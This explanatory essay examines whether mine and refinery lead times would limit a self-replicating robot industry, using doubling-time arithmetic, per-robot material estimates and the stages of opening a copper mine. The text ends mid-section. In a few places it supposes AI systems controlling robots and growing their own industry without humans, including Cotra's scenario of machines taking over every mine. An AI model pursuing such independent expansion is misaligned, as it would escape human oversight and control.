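# Mining and refining lead times as a limit on self-replicating robot industry

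## Why a closed robot loop needs mines and refineries

A closed replication loop is a set of robots, factories, mines and power plants that together make more of themselves from raw materials, without outside supplies. The world economy does this if its workers count as part of the loop, but no smaller group has managed it. Interest in a smaller loop has grown with the prospect of AI that could direct robots through any physical task, because a loop without human workers could grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves.

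*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the institute Forethought, describes how robot factories might build more and better robot factories, which in turn build more. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if this growth is fast, a nation leading in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. In a later Forethought podcast interview, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the speakers ask whether one leading country could outgrow the entire world.

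Sceptics reply that robots are mostly metal, which must be mined and refined. When the note appeared on the forum LessWrong as *the industrial explosion*, one commenter objected that factories cannot make more factories from nothing, and that a large new demand for energy and raw materials would immediately drive up their prices. Prices rise sharply when supply cannot grow quickly, and new mines are slow to open. So the dispute is mainly about whether a small group (a company, a state, or AI systems that control robots) could expand a robot industry without depending on anyone else's mines.

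### Closure, doubling time and lead time

Closure is the share of its inputs, usually measured by mass, that a loop makes for itself. A loop can copy its machines with very little closure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a plant of the Japanese company Fanuc where robots assemble robots of their own kind, "given parts". Those parts, and the metal in them, come from outside the loop.

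Nearly full closure is far easier to reach than full closure. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) explain why this is so for a factory on the Moon. Electronics and computer chips weigh little, but the equipment that makes them is heavy and would absorb much of the industry's effort. However, if an industry stops short of full closure, its imports grow as it does. A loop that imports 5% of its mass needs twice as much imported material after one doubling and about a thousand times as much after ten.

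Measuring closure by mass can overstate how self-sufficient a loop is. Suppose, for illustration, that each 60 kg robot, with the plant and power equipment built for it, takes 500 kg of steel, 80 kg of aluminium, 50 kg of copper, 10 kg of silicon and 3 kg of neodymium magnets (strong permanent magnets for the motors). The magnets are less than half a percent of the 643 kg total. A loop that made everything else would have a closure above 99%, but it could not finish a single robot of this design without buying magnets.

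Doubling time is the time the loop takes to double its stock of robots and equipment. Lead time is the time from starting a mine or plant to its first output. Lead times for the same mine can differ by many years, depending on whether a writer counts from the discovery of the deposit or from the start of construction.

The copper in a robot's joint motors begins as ore, rock in which copper may make up half a percent of the mass, a share called the ore grade. The 50 kg of copper in the illustrative case would then require ten tonnes of ore per robot, before any losses. Crews blast the rock and truck it to mills, which grind it to powder. In tanks of water and chemicals, air bubbles lift out the copper-bearing grains and leave most of the worthless rock behind. The product, called concentrate, is perhaps a quarter copper. A smelter drives off the sulphur and separates the iron as slag, leaving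 metal about 99% pure. Motor wire needs purer copper because impurities raise electrical resistance. A refinery therefore hangs slabs of the metal in acid and passes a current through them for days, and the copper dissolves and settles on thin sheets at about 99.99% purity. Refining, in the broad sense, covers all the chemical and electrical steps that turn ore or concentrate into material pure enough to use. Only after these steps can a factory cast the copper into rod, draw it into wire, coat the wire and wind it round the motor's core.

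### Metal in the ground and metal per year

Arguments about metal shortages often confuse how much metal is in the ground, how much the world produces each year, and how long new production takes to begin, which is the lead time. Geologists and mining companies classify metal in the ground as resources and reserves. A resource is a measured deposit that may be worth mining, and a reserve is the part that a company has shown it can mine at a profit. Annual production depends on the mines and refineries that are running now. A sceptic can argue that lead times are a limit while accepting that there is plenty of metal in the ground.

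In the illustrative case, the loop uses 50,000 tonnes of copper a year. Suppose the group owns a deposit containing five million tonnes, enough for a century at that rate. If the mine takes eight years to open, the copper for every robot built in that time has to come from other producers, however large the deposit is. But low world production of a metal does not prove that it is scarce, since there may have been no demand for more.

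How much a delay of eight years would hurt depends on how fast the loop would otherwise grow.

### The estimate of one year

Davidson and Hadshar use two approaches to estimate how long it would take to double the number of robots with today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to run it. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They expect replication to require a whole set of factories, in which machines make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than a humanoid robot that builds a copy of itself. They warn that their work is a rough research note and that they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

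One side is the factory. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new factory each year, the stock of factories can double in a year; if it turns out half as much, doubling takes two years. So:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value added per year

Value added is what a factory's output is worth minus the cost of the materials, parts and energy it bought. In the note, dividing $5.4 billion of capital by $2.6 billion of value added gives about two years for the whole US manufacturing sector in 2022. (The note's summary table inverts the fraction, but the worked example has it right.)

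The units are wrong and should be trillions of dollars. Data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, put manufacturing's fixed assets at $5,464 billion in 2022, as republished in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts the sector's value added at $2,684 billion. Because the error affects both figures equally, the ratio is still correct, at 5,464 ÷ 2,684 = 2.04 years.

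Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build, though they consider this a small factor, since determined builders have put up very ambitious factories in less than a year. The ratio also ignores the cost of human labour, very roughly half of the total, but they think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for that. Finally, they estimate that superhuman AI direction of machines and robots could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings it to roughly one year or less.

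Nearly all of the fall from two years to one comes from that last factor, which rests on thin evidence. It is derived from studies of people and firms, which found that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the top firms about three times. Together these would give a factor of six, which was reduced because building new factories quickly is hard. A better manager may well get twice the output from an assembly hall, but it is much less obvious that one could do the same with a refining tank, where the current and the chemistry limit the rate.

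A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times the hours, and at twice the average productivity its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots now cost $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in about five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too simple, for two reasons. First, the $100,000 covers only a robot's share of a factory that will last for years. If accountants spread the factory's cost over ten years while the robots double every year, each generation of robots has to cover ten times as much of that cost. Second, building faster costs more. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require new ones in weeks. They expect both extra costs to fade at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years.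 Then they halve it, assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would supply it almost free. That again gives about a year or less, though they give this method less weight than the factory ratio.

The note's main text puts the doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix concludes that it is a few years, rather than months or decades, and cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years. A mine that takes four years to open would set a loop back four doublings at the fast rate, but only one or two at the slow rate.

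### Which capital is in the ratio

The $5,464 billion covers only American manufacturing. Primary metals, which include steelworks, smelters and metal refineries, account for $249 billion of it, or under 5%, according to CEIC. Chemical products, including medicines, account for $1,488 billion, and food, drink and tobacco for $528 billion. The ratio therefore describes a sector that a robot loop would only partly copy.

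The ratio leaves out mines and power plants because the Bureau's *Table 3.1ESI. Current-Cost Net Stock of Private Fixed Assets by Industry* lists mining and utilities separately from manufacturing. All private nonresidential fixed assets in the United States totaled $33.7 trillion in 2022, according to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* series, so manufacturing is about a sixth of the total. The factories counted in the ratio buy their ore and most of their electricity from industries in the other five-sixths, or from abroad.

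In money terms, the omission may not matter very much. Adding an industry to the calculation averages its ratio of capital to yearly value added with the existing ratio, weighted by value added. If, to use invented numbers, mining and power needed five dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly value added and supplied a tenth of the combined value added, the doubling time would rise from 2.04 years to 2.3.

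The larger problem is that the ratio, which is strictly a payback time, includes no delay between paying for a machine and using it. If every new machine started work as soon as it was paid for and helped to build the next, the stock would double in only 1.4 years (2.04 times the natural logarithm of 2), ignoring wear. In practice, there is a delay before new capital can be used. Davidson and Hadshar consider this delay for factories and find it small, but they don't account for it in mines or refineries because they guess that raw materials will not hold growth back. The robot-payback figure has the same gap, because the $100,000 buys a robot whose copper somebody else has already mined.

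Their doubling times shrink as production grows and robots become cheaper, eventually to days or weeks. But they caution that another kind of physical capital could become the bottleneck if it improves more slowly and has no substitute. Mines and refineries are plausible candidates.

### Could a mine run without people?

A closed robot loop requires machines that can do every physical job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when such machines will exist. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. They discuss what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots so that they can keep growing their own population without human work. Her test is whether the systems would maintain themselves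 and expand if a plague killed everyone. The definition includes mining because the systems would eventually have to dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

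Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their different views of what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI. Manufacturers already make robots by the thousand, so better AI could be put to use in them, and she expects general-purpose robotics to take on mining, power construction and repair together, much as language models learned coding and conversation at around the same time. Lee also blames the hardware, because robot hands lack the touch of human ones and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week makes no economic sense. Even from a working prototype, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He draws on his own experience of having written six years earlier that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, which they still are not.

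Lee argues that machines may do 99% of a job, but a person has to be on hand for the rest, and such jobs are scattered across the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people among millions of robots might be enough. Lee says no. He suggests tens of millions at one point but later admits that he does not know the number.

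Reliable robots would answer his argument, which is about keeping a working mine going, but they would not by themselves answer the objection about lead times. In Cotra's plague scenario, the machines take over every working mine and smelter on Earth, so lead times would hardly matter until the loop outgrew them. Even if Cotra is right about the robots, a small group that shares the planet with everyone else would have to open its own mines or get metal from people who have them.

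### NASA's factory on the Moon

In a 1980 summer study for NASA, engineers sketched a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build more of itself from raw rock (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Mining robots would strip the soil around the factory, a chemical section would separate it into elements, partly by leaching with hydrofluoric acid, and other sections would cast, machine and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components each year. The designers picked one year as a trial value, so its agreement with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate does not confirm that estimate.

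More useful is what the study found about closure. Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For any one element this extraction ratio is

R = O ÷ (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemistry recovers. If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil in turn, the hardest element sets the ratio for the whole. A factory designed around 18 elements reached full closure at a ratio of 45. With the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, the ratio was 2,984. Yet all the mixes they tried passed 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14, so going from there to full closure with the 84 elements meant digging at least 200 times as much soil. Their advice was to consider importing the last 5 to 10% as "vitamin" parts. They also separate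 the question whether a factory can make enough of every part from the question whether it can make them fast enough, and a long lead time is a failure to make them fast enough.

On the Moon, a factory's ore is the ordinary soil beside it, and there is no local market. On Earth, ores are far richer than ordinary soil but occur only in certain places, often under someone else's control, and a group can buy metal instead of mining it. An analyst testing the sceptics' answer therefore has to start with which materials the loop uses and how much of each, since the supply of a single element can limit how fast everything else grows. The next step is to estimate how long each material takes to get from an untouched deposit or an empty site to metal of usable purity. Tireless robots could shorten some of that time by doing the labour faster, but not all of it. The remaining delay matters only for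 materials that the group cannot buy in the amounts it needs, since sellers may raise the price or their governments may forbid the sale.

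## The materials the loop needs

A materials list for a single product covers the metal in it and the metal lost in making it. An industry that copies itself needs a longer list, because each added robot also requires more machine tools, factory floor, power plant and wiring. The most common mistake is to count only the robot, which accounts for 60 kg of the assumed 643 kg in the illustrative case.

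### Growth, wear and scrap

For each material, the mass needed per robot is roughly

m = r + k × (g + w)

where r is the amount in the robot itself, k the amount in the plant and power equipment behind each robot of yearly output, g the yearly growth in output (1 for a loop that doubles every year), and w the share of the plant that wears out each year. Growth belongs in the formula because an existing factory can make next year's robots without new steel, and only extra output calls for a bigger one. Suppose that for copper r is 6 kg, k is 40 kg and w is a tenth. A loop that doubles every year then needs 50 kg of copper per robot. One that doubles every two years needs 27 kg, and one that has stopped growing needs 10 kg. The assumed figures in the illustrative case therefore suit a loop that doubles about once a year and are too high for a slower one.

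Robots also wear out. In *The next commodity battleground*, an analysis for the commodity consultancy CRU, Nikolic assumes that a humanoid lasts seven years on average. If output doubles every year, the robots due for replacement, built seven years ago, equal only 1/128 of this year's output, which is small enough to ignore. Parts that wear out sooner matter more. Actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints, make up about 56% of a humanoid's weight, according to an estimate by the research firm IDTechEx in Industry Europe's *Trends and outlook for actuators*. If actuators lasted only a year, half of those the loop made at that growth rate would be replacements for existing robots.

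Building robots also produces scrap. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) gives a formula that adds up four amounts for each material: what stays in the finished robot, what the tools cut away, what goes into moulds and supports, and what is lost in failed builds. National figures suggest how large the last three are. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly *Mineral Commodity Summaries*, estimates that American firms recovered 760,000 tonnes of copper from manufacturing scrap in 2025. That is about a quarter of the country's copper supply. The share for aluminium is also about a quarter, based on figures from Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*. So factories may have to take in a third more metal than leaves in their products. A loop can melt its own cuttings, so most of this extra metal adds furnace work rather than demand for ore.

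### What analysts find in a humanoid

Nikolic estimates that a humanoid contains 17 to 25 kg of aluminium, 4 to 8 kg of copper, 4 to 8 kg of battery metals (lithium, nickel and cobalt) and 1 to 2 kg of rare earths. In a 60 kg robot, that would leave 17 to 34 kg for steel, plastics and everything else.

Estimates for copper differ widely. *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, by Adamas Intelligence, a research firm that covers rare earths and battery metals, estimates that ten billion 60 kg robots would contain four times current yearly copper production, or about 9 kg each. A news report by S&P Global (2026) repeats this multiple but also cites a study by S&P's own analysts, who expect ten billion robots to need 16.5 million tonnes. If that is the total for the whole fleet, each robot needs under 2 kg, less than a fifth of the Adamas figure. The difference hardly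 affects the illustrative case, where most of the assumed 50 kg of copper is in the plant.

Magnets matter more, because nearly all of them are in the robot. Argus Media quotes industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg per humanoid. Nikolic's 1 to 2 kg is lower if he means whole magnets. If he means only the rare-earth metal, which is about 30% of a magnet's mass, it corresponds to 3 to 7 kg of magnets. Adamas Intelligence expected ten billion robots to need 186 times the world's yearly output of rare-earth magnets, though its managing director later told S&P Global "more than 100 times". World output is at most about 300,000 tonnes, so the two multiples imply roughly 5.6 kg and 3 kg per robot. The assumed 3 kg is reasonable but could be low by a factor of two, and Adamas Intelligence expects the number of motors per robot to rise from about 36 towards 78.

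The illustrative case leaves out the battery. Adamas Intelligence treats a pack of 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) as typical and estimates that it lasts about eight hours of mixed work, so owners who want robots to work around the clock would buy spare packs.

### The plant and the power supply

These estimates cover only the robot, so the plant's materials have to be estimated with engineering arithmetic. Starting with solar power, suppose that each kilowatt of panels takes 2 kg of purified silicon, 4 kg of copper, 8 kg of aluminium and 50 kg of steel for frames and posts. These are round assumptions, and actual plants differ by a factor of two or so. The 10 kg of silicon in the illustrative case would then be enough for 5 kilowatts of panels, which would also need 20 kg of copper, 40 kg of aluminium and 250 kg of steel.

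Five kilowatts of panels in a sunny place deliver about one kilowatt on average, allowing for night and cloud. Adamas Intelligence puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus robot at about 500 watts in heavy work, which leaves around half a kilowatt per robot for all the factories, mines and refineries in the loop. That is tight, and a loop with energy-intensive refineries might need twice as many panels. With nuclear or gas power instead, the loop would not need silicon for panels.

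The mass of machine tools needed per robot is the mass of a tool times the hours it takes to make a robot's parts, divided by the hours the tool runs in a year. If the parts take 100 hours on five-tonne machines that each run 8,000 hours a year, the tools add about 60 kg per robot. After the steel for the panels, the tools and the robot itself, about 170 kg of the assumed 500 kg remains for buildings, furnaces, power lines, mine trucks and refineries, which looks like too little.

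A check based on cost supports the same conclusion. American manufacturing holds about two dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly value added, and in a closed loop the whole price of a robot is value added somewhere inside the loop. A $100,000 robot would then need $200,000 of plant for each robot made per year. If industrial machinery costs $30 a kilogram, as a five-tonne machining centre priced at $150,000 would, that plant would weigh 6.7 tonnes, against 583 kg in the illustrative case. A $30,000 robot would need about two tonnes of plant. Some of this capital is software and research, which weigh nothing, but some is buildings, which weigh far more per dollar than machines. The assumed figures for steel and copper could therefore be too low by a factor of three to ten, and they are much less likely to be too high.

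### Demand against world output

Building one million robots a year would require the quantities below. The figures for 2025 world output come from the US Geological Survey's 2026 summaries, in the chapters on iron and steel (Tuck), aluminium (Merrill), copper (Flanagan) and silicon (USGS staff). The magnet row uses oxide of neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths sold together as NdPr. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) puts world use at 108,000 tonnes, 97% of it for magnets. The oxide is about 86% metal, so 3 kg of magnets needs about 1.05 kg of oxide.

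| Material | Assumed kg per robot | Demand, tonnes a year | World output in 2025, tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 500 | 500,000 | 1,900 million | 0.03% |
| Aluminium (from ore) | 80 | 80,000 | 74 million | 0.11% |
| Copper (refined) | 50 | 50,000 | 29 million | 0.17% |
| Silicon metal | 10 | 10,000 | 4.6 million | 0.22% |
| Magnets, as NdPr oxide | 1.05 | 1,050 | 108,000 | 1.0% |

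The loop's share of world output depends on which world figure is used. All rare earths together came to 390,000 tonnes of oxide in 2025, and against that total the loop's share falls to 0.27%. But much of the total is cerium and lanthanum, which sell for under two dollars a kilogram and are little use in strong magnets. The silicon figure is also too broad, because it covers ordinary furnace metal, only some of which is refined to the purity solar cells need. For copper, the stricter comparison is with mine output of 23 million tonnes, since a closed loop starts from ore. That raises the share to 0.22%.

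Magnet makers also lose a lot of material in cutting and grinding. S&P Global estimates that recycling supplies 34% of the world's NdPr, much of it from factory scrap. If the loop had similar losses and could not recover them, its share would be closer to 1.5%.

Comparing demand with reserves is a frequent mistake because it ignores how long mining takes. Ten billion robots at the assumed 50 kg of copper each would take 500 million tonnes, about half of the 980 million tonnes of reserves that Flanagan gives. At the 2025 rate, the world's mines would need 22 years to produce that much, with nothing left for other uses. A multiple such as "186 times current output" overstates the increase in production that the world needs, because it compares a whole fleet with a single year of production. Adamas Intelligence spreads the fleet over the years to 2040, with about half of it built in the final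 year, and arrives at a 93-fold increase.

### Materials used in grams

Some materials are easy to overlook because each robot needs so little of them. The amounts below are assumptions, rougher than those in the table.

Dysprosium is a rare earth that helps a magnet keep its strength when the motor gets hot. If we assume it makes up 2% of the magnet, each robot needs 60 g, and making a million robots a year takes 60 tonnes. The USGS does not publish a world output figure for dysprosium alone. Caremag, a refinery planned in France, would produce 500 tonnes of dysprosium oxide a year, and a loop making about seven million robots a year would use all of it.

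Some power chips contain gallium, but according to WisdomTree's *Humanoid robots could drive new demand for critical minerals*, the quantities in chips are usually tiny next to copper. Magnets may use more, since some makers add a little gallium to them. Assuming the magnets are 0.2% gallium, a robot needs 6 g. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world produced 900 tonnes of newly produced gallium in 2025, so a million robots would take 0.7% of that year's output. Existing plants could produce about 1,700 tonnes a year. Nearly all gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore.

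The solar panels contain silver. Assuming 10 g per kilowatt, the five kilowatts of panels behind each robot hold 50 g. Tin, mostly in the solder of circuit boards and panels, might come to 100 g per robot.

Tungsten is in the hard carbide tips of cutting tools, which wear away as they cut. About 60% of the tungsten used in the United States goes into carbide parts for cutting and resisting wear. If that share held worldwide, these parts would take about 27 g of tungsten per tonne of steel produced, or 13 g for the assumed 500 kg. Gears and joint housings need far more cutting than girders, so 100 g is a safer allowance.

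### Which material runs short first

The number of robots per year that would use all of a material is the material's yearly world output divided by the mass each robot needs. The lower thresholds are a tenth and a hundredth of that number. The lithium row uses Adamas Intelligence's estimate that ten billion robots, with one battery pack each, would take 14 times the current yearly lithium output.

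| Material | Robots a year at 1% | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets, as NdPr oxide | 1.0 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Gallium | 1.5 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| Silicon metal | 4.6 million | 46 million | 460 million |
| Silver | 5.2 million | 52 million | 520 million |
| Copper | 5.8 million | 58 million | 580 million |
| Lithium, one pack | 7.1 million | 71 million | 710 million |
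| Tungsten | 8.5 million | 85 million | 850 million |
| Aluminium | 9.3 million | 93 million | 930 million |
| Tin | 29 million | 290 million | 2.9 billion |
| Steel | 38 million | 380 million | 3.8 billion |

The loop runs short of magnets first. To make ten million robots a year, it would need a tenth of the magnet metal neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) the world now uses, whether it bought the metal or produced its own. At 58 million robots a year, it would need a tenth of the world's refined copper, which is more than Peru mines in a year.

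These gaps are narrower than they look because the loop grows by doubling. Starting from one million robots a year, it would need nearly seven doublings to match current world use of magnet material, nine for copper and twelve for steel. A tenfold error in any row would shift the date when the loop matches world use by a little over three doublings.

Two of the assumptions could change the order in which materials run short. Copper would run short before magnets if the loop needed more than about 280 kg per robot, five or six times the assumed figure, which is possible given the check on plant cost. Lithium could also run short sooner if the loop ran day and night on solar power alone, because it would need to store about 12 kWh per robot for use overnight. With the robot's own 2.3 kWh added, lithium would reach 100% at about 115 million robots a year, almost level with magnets. Shutting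 the energy-intensive plants at night would avoid much of this storage but leave equipment idle.

### What substitution changes

Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cable and electrical equipment. Aluminium conducts about 60% as well as copper, so a cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. If the loop replaced 40 kg of the 50 kg of copper per robot with 20 kg of aluminium, there would be enough copper for 2.9 billion robots a year, but enough aluminium for only 740 million instead of 930 million. The limit set by the two metals together would rise only from 580 million to 740 million. Aluminium reduces performance more in a motor, where the slots for the windings are a fixed size. The wire heats up more at the same current, and at equal heat the motor gives about 22% less torque.

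Replacing the magnets would shorten the list of materials more. Ferrite, a cheap ceramic made mainly from iron oxide, contains no neodymium, but it stores perhaps a tenth as much magnetic energy as the strongest neodymium magnets of the same volume. Ferrite motors would have to be bigger and heavier, and in a humanoid, extra weight in the wrist also loads the elbow and shoulder. Motors with no permanent magnets also work, and Renault has sold cars with them since 2012. S&P Global says such cars typically need larger batteries for comparable performance, and Adamas Intelligence says magnet-free motors would need more copper.

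No large robot maker has chosen motors without neodymium magnets so far. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a patent count in the evidenceengineering newsletter, found these magnets in every major humanoid in commercial development and no patents on alternatives designed for humanoid actuators. This shows what makers preferred while they could buy magnets, but it is weak evidence about what a loop could do without them. The newsletter also notes that carmakers have worked on motors with less rare earth since the mid-2000s. A loop could also save its magnets for the humanoids and use magnet-free motors in pumps, conveyors and machine tools, where weight hardly matters.

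Iron-phosphate batteries need no nickel or cobalt, but they need phosphate and still need lithium. They store less energy per kilogram than nickel-based cells, which is why WisdomTree expects humanoids, with their small packs, to use nickel-based ones. If an iron-phosphate pack held two-thirds as much energy for its weight, the eight-hour robot would run for a little over five hours. The extra weight hardly matters for stationary batteries beside a solar plant.

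The materials used in grams are harder to replace. The International Energy Agency ranks gallium, the magnet rare earths and tungsten among the minerals most exposed to supply trouble, partly because they have few good substitutes. Ordinary silicon chips can do much of what gallium chips do in a motor drive, but they produce more waste heat. Makers can leave dysprosium out of the magnets if the motors stay cool enough, which means running them below full power or adding cooling. The USGS lists carbides of other metals, ceramics and tool steel as alternatives to tungsten in cutting tools, but notes that most of them reduce tungsten use without eliminating it. Tool steel also has to cut more slowly. If machining took three times as long, the loop would need three times as many machine tools, or about 190 kg per robot instead of 60.

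## Opening a mine

A loop that digs its own copper has to move far more rock than metal. The ore it needs each year is

ore = copper ÷ (grade × recovery)

where recovery is the share of the ore's copper that the mill captures. At Kamoa-Kakula, a large mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, recovery was 87.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Ivanhoe Reports 76,401 mt Q3 Copper in Saleable Products at Kamoa-Kakula* (2026). If ordinary ore with 0.5% copper gave the same recovery, the 50,000 tonnes in the illustrative case would take 11.4 million tonnes of ore a year, or about 31,000 tonnes a day. Smelting and refining lose a few percent more.

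Most large copper mines are open pits, where crews also have to remove barren rock. If they remove two tonnes of it for each tonne of ore, the mine would move 34 million tonnes of rock and ore a year, about 310 loads a day for 300-tonne trucks. Nearly all the ore leaves the mill as tailings, a slurry of ground rock and water. Over twenty years, the mine would leave more than 200 million tonnes of tailings behind a dam. The loop's steel and aluminium together might need only 1.2 million tonnes of ore a year, because iron ore and bauxite are many times richer than copper ore.

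This is a medium-sized copper mine by industry standards. Lundin Mining expects 135,000 to 145,000 tonnes of copper this year from Candelaria and 130,000 to 140,000 from Caserones, both in northern Chile, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Lundin keeps forecast despite Chile winter storm shutting Caserones* (2026). The loop would need a little over a third of either mine's copper. But if the loop's output doubled every year, it would need all of Candelaria's copper after about eighteen months.

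### From bare ground to a resource

Opening a mine starts with exploration. Geologists map the rocks, sample soils, measure magnetism from the air and drill the most promising spots, most of which contain nothing worth mining. The World Bank's *From Commodity Discovery to Production* (2016) gives two copper mines as examples, one in the United States and one in Mongolia, where exploration took four to five years. It can take much longer. At Kamoa-Kakula, exploration began in 1997 and the Kamoa deposit was discovered in 2008, according to Kamoa Copper, which runs the mine. The time needed depends on the geology, though a company with more money can search more places at once.

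Most lead-time statistics start at discovery and so leave out exploration. A loop could often skip exploration too, because companies already know of many deposits that nobody has mined. MinEx Consulting's *Are we finding enough copper and gold to meet our future needs?* (2025) argues that the industry's inability to build new mines will limit copper supply over the next decade, and that a shortage of discoveries will matter only later. MinEx is the firm of Richard Schodde, an Australian mineral economist who keeps a database of discoveries.

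After a discovery, rigs drill a grid of holes and pull up cores of rock, which laboratories test for metal. The grid has to be tighter where the grade changes over short distances, so the number of holes depends on the geology. The speed of drilling depends on how many rigs the company can afford. A small company that has to raise funds after each drilling season may take five years to do work that a rich company could finish in two. Proving a deposit in the United States can take years and sometimes cost more than a billion dollars, according to *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), a study by S&P Global's research arm.

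Metallurgical tests can begin with the first cores. Technicians grind samples and float them in small tanks to learn how fine the powder has to be, which chemicals work and how much copper they can recover. Ore may behave differently in different parts of a deposit, so they need samples from all over it. Difficult ores also need a pilot plant. Each round of tests takes months. The work is mostly engineering, and in a well-planned project it happens while the rigs are still drilling.

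### Studies, permits and money

A pre-feasibility study compares ways of mining the deposit so the company can choose one. A full feasibility study then works out the chosen design in enough detail for a bank to lend against it. Each usually takes about a year, and the engineering determines how long unless someone stops the work. Ivanhoe Mines' *Ivanhoe updates Kakula Copper Mine construction progress* (2019) reports that the owners of Kakula, the richer deposit beside Kamoa, announced a pre-feasibility study in February 2019 and expected the full study early the next year. Studies also go out of date, and a company may have to redo them if the copper price falls or the project changes hands.

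How long permitting takes depends on the law. A mine needs rights to the land and the minerals, approval of its effects on water, air and wildlife, and often the agreement of people who live nearby. According to the World Bank, a mining licence takes two to three years on average in Africa. Manalo (2023), who runs S&P Global's yearly count of mine lead times, puts permitting at seven to ten years in the United States, compared with about two years in Canada and Australia.

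The American process is slowest on federal land, which makes up almost half of the eleven western states. In the process Bonakdarpour and colleagues describe, the company first submits a detailed plan of operations, and years often pass before the agencies accept it as complete. Only then can they begin an environmental impact statement, which the government expects to take about four years. Several agencies can ask for changes along the way, and opponents can still go to court afterward.

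A two-year permitting time in Canada is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same article by Manalo. Canadian mines took nearly 26 months longer than the world average to get from discovery to the end of their studies, and he notes that people in the industry often blame permitting. Some of the delay caused by the law may therefore be counted as study time, because companies gather evidence for the regulator before they apply.

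Financing depends mainly on the price of the metal. Building the first stage of Kakula would cost an estimated $1.1 billion, and lenders rarely commit that much before they have seen a study and the main permits. According to Manalo, the Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines started production twelve years after its studies ended. During those years it changed owners several times and had trouble raising capital.

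### Construction

Building a mine starts with reaching the ore, which in an open pit means stripping off the soil and barren rock above it. If the mine in the illustrative case had 40 million tonnes to clear, the fleet that later feeds the mill would need more than a year to do it. Extra trucks would shorten this as long as the pit had room for them.

Depth matters more in underground mines, and fewer machines can work at once because only one crew fits at the end of a tunnel. Kakula's ore is shallow, so its builders dug sloping tunnels instead of a deep shaft to haul out ore. In mid-2019 they had three crews underground and planned to add three more once they had finished the first ventilation shaft and fitted its fans. Until then, the air supply limited how fast they could dig. The ore at Resolution, a planned copper mine in Arizona, is a kilometre down, so Manalo expects construction there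 to take longer than usual.

Builders put up the mill and the tailings dam while the mine is being dug, and engineering determines how quickly both are finished. Large grinding mills are made to order and can take a year or more to arrive, so builders like to order them early. The dam's first wall has to be in place before the mill can run, and crews build it in layers, compacting each one. Kakula's planners reduced this work by deciding to pump about 55% of the mine's tailings back underground to fill the worked-out spaces.

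Ramp-up comes next and may take a few months or a few years, as operators learn to run the plant and miners open enough working areas to feed it. Kamoa-Kakula declared commercial production five weeks after its first concentrate, but it had stockpiled ore beforehand.

These stages overlap, so the time to open a mine is not the sum of their lengths. For 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, S&P Global's data give an average of 11.9 years from discovery to the end of studies, 1.5 years more to the decision to build, and 2.3 years of construction. For the 34 copper mines among them, the averages are 12.4, 1.4 and 2.4 years. In both groups, about 85% of the time comes before the decision to build. Drilling, tests and studies would not take twelve years even if done back to back. At Kakula, about three years passed between discovery and the start of work on the mill. Much of the average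 must be time spent waiting for a better price, a new owner, a permit or more cash.

### What S&P Global's averages measure

Sceptics usually rely on a single number for how long a mine takes to open. The latest comes from S&P Global's July 2026 study. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) found an average of 16 years from discovery to production across 232 projects. The average was 14 years for the 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for the 29 projects that have completed feasibility studies but are not yet operating. The previous edition, *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025), found that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 took 17.8 years, nearly three times as long as those opened in the 1990s.

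Part of that rise comes from how S&P Global chose the sample. The 2026 edition counts only mines that were both discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025, so it excludes mines that opened in the 1990s more than ten years after discovery.

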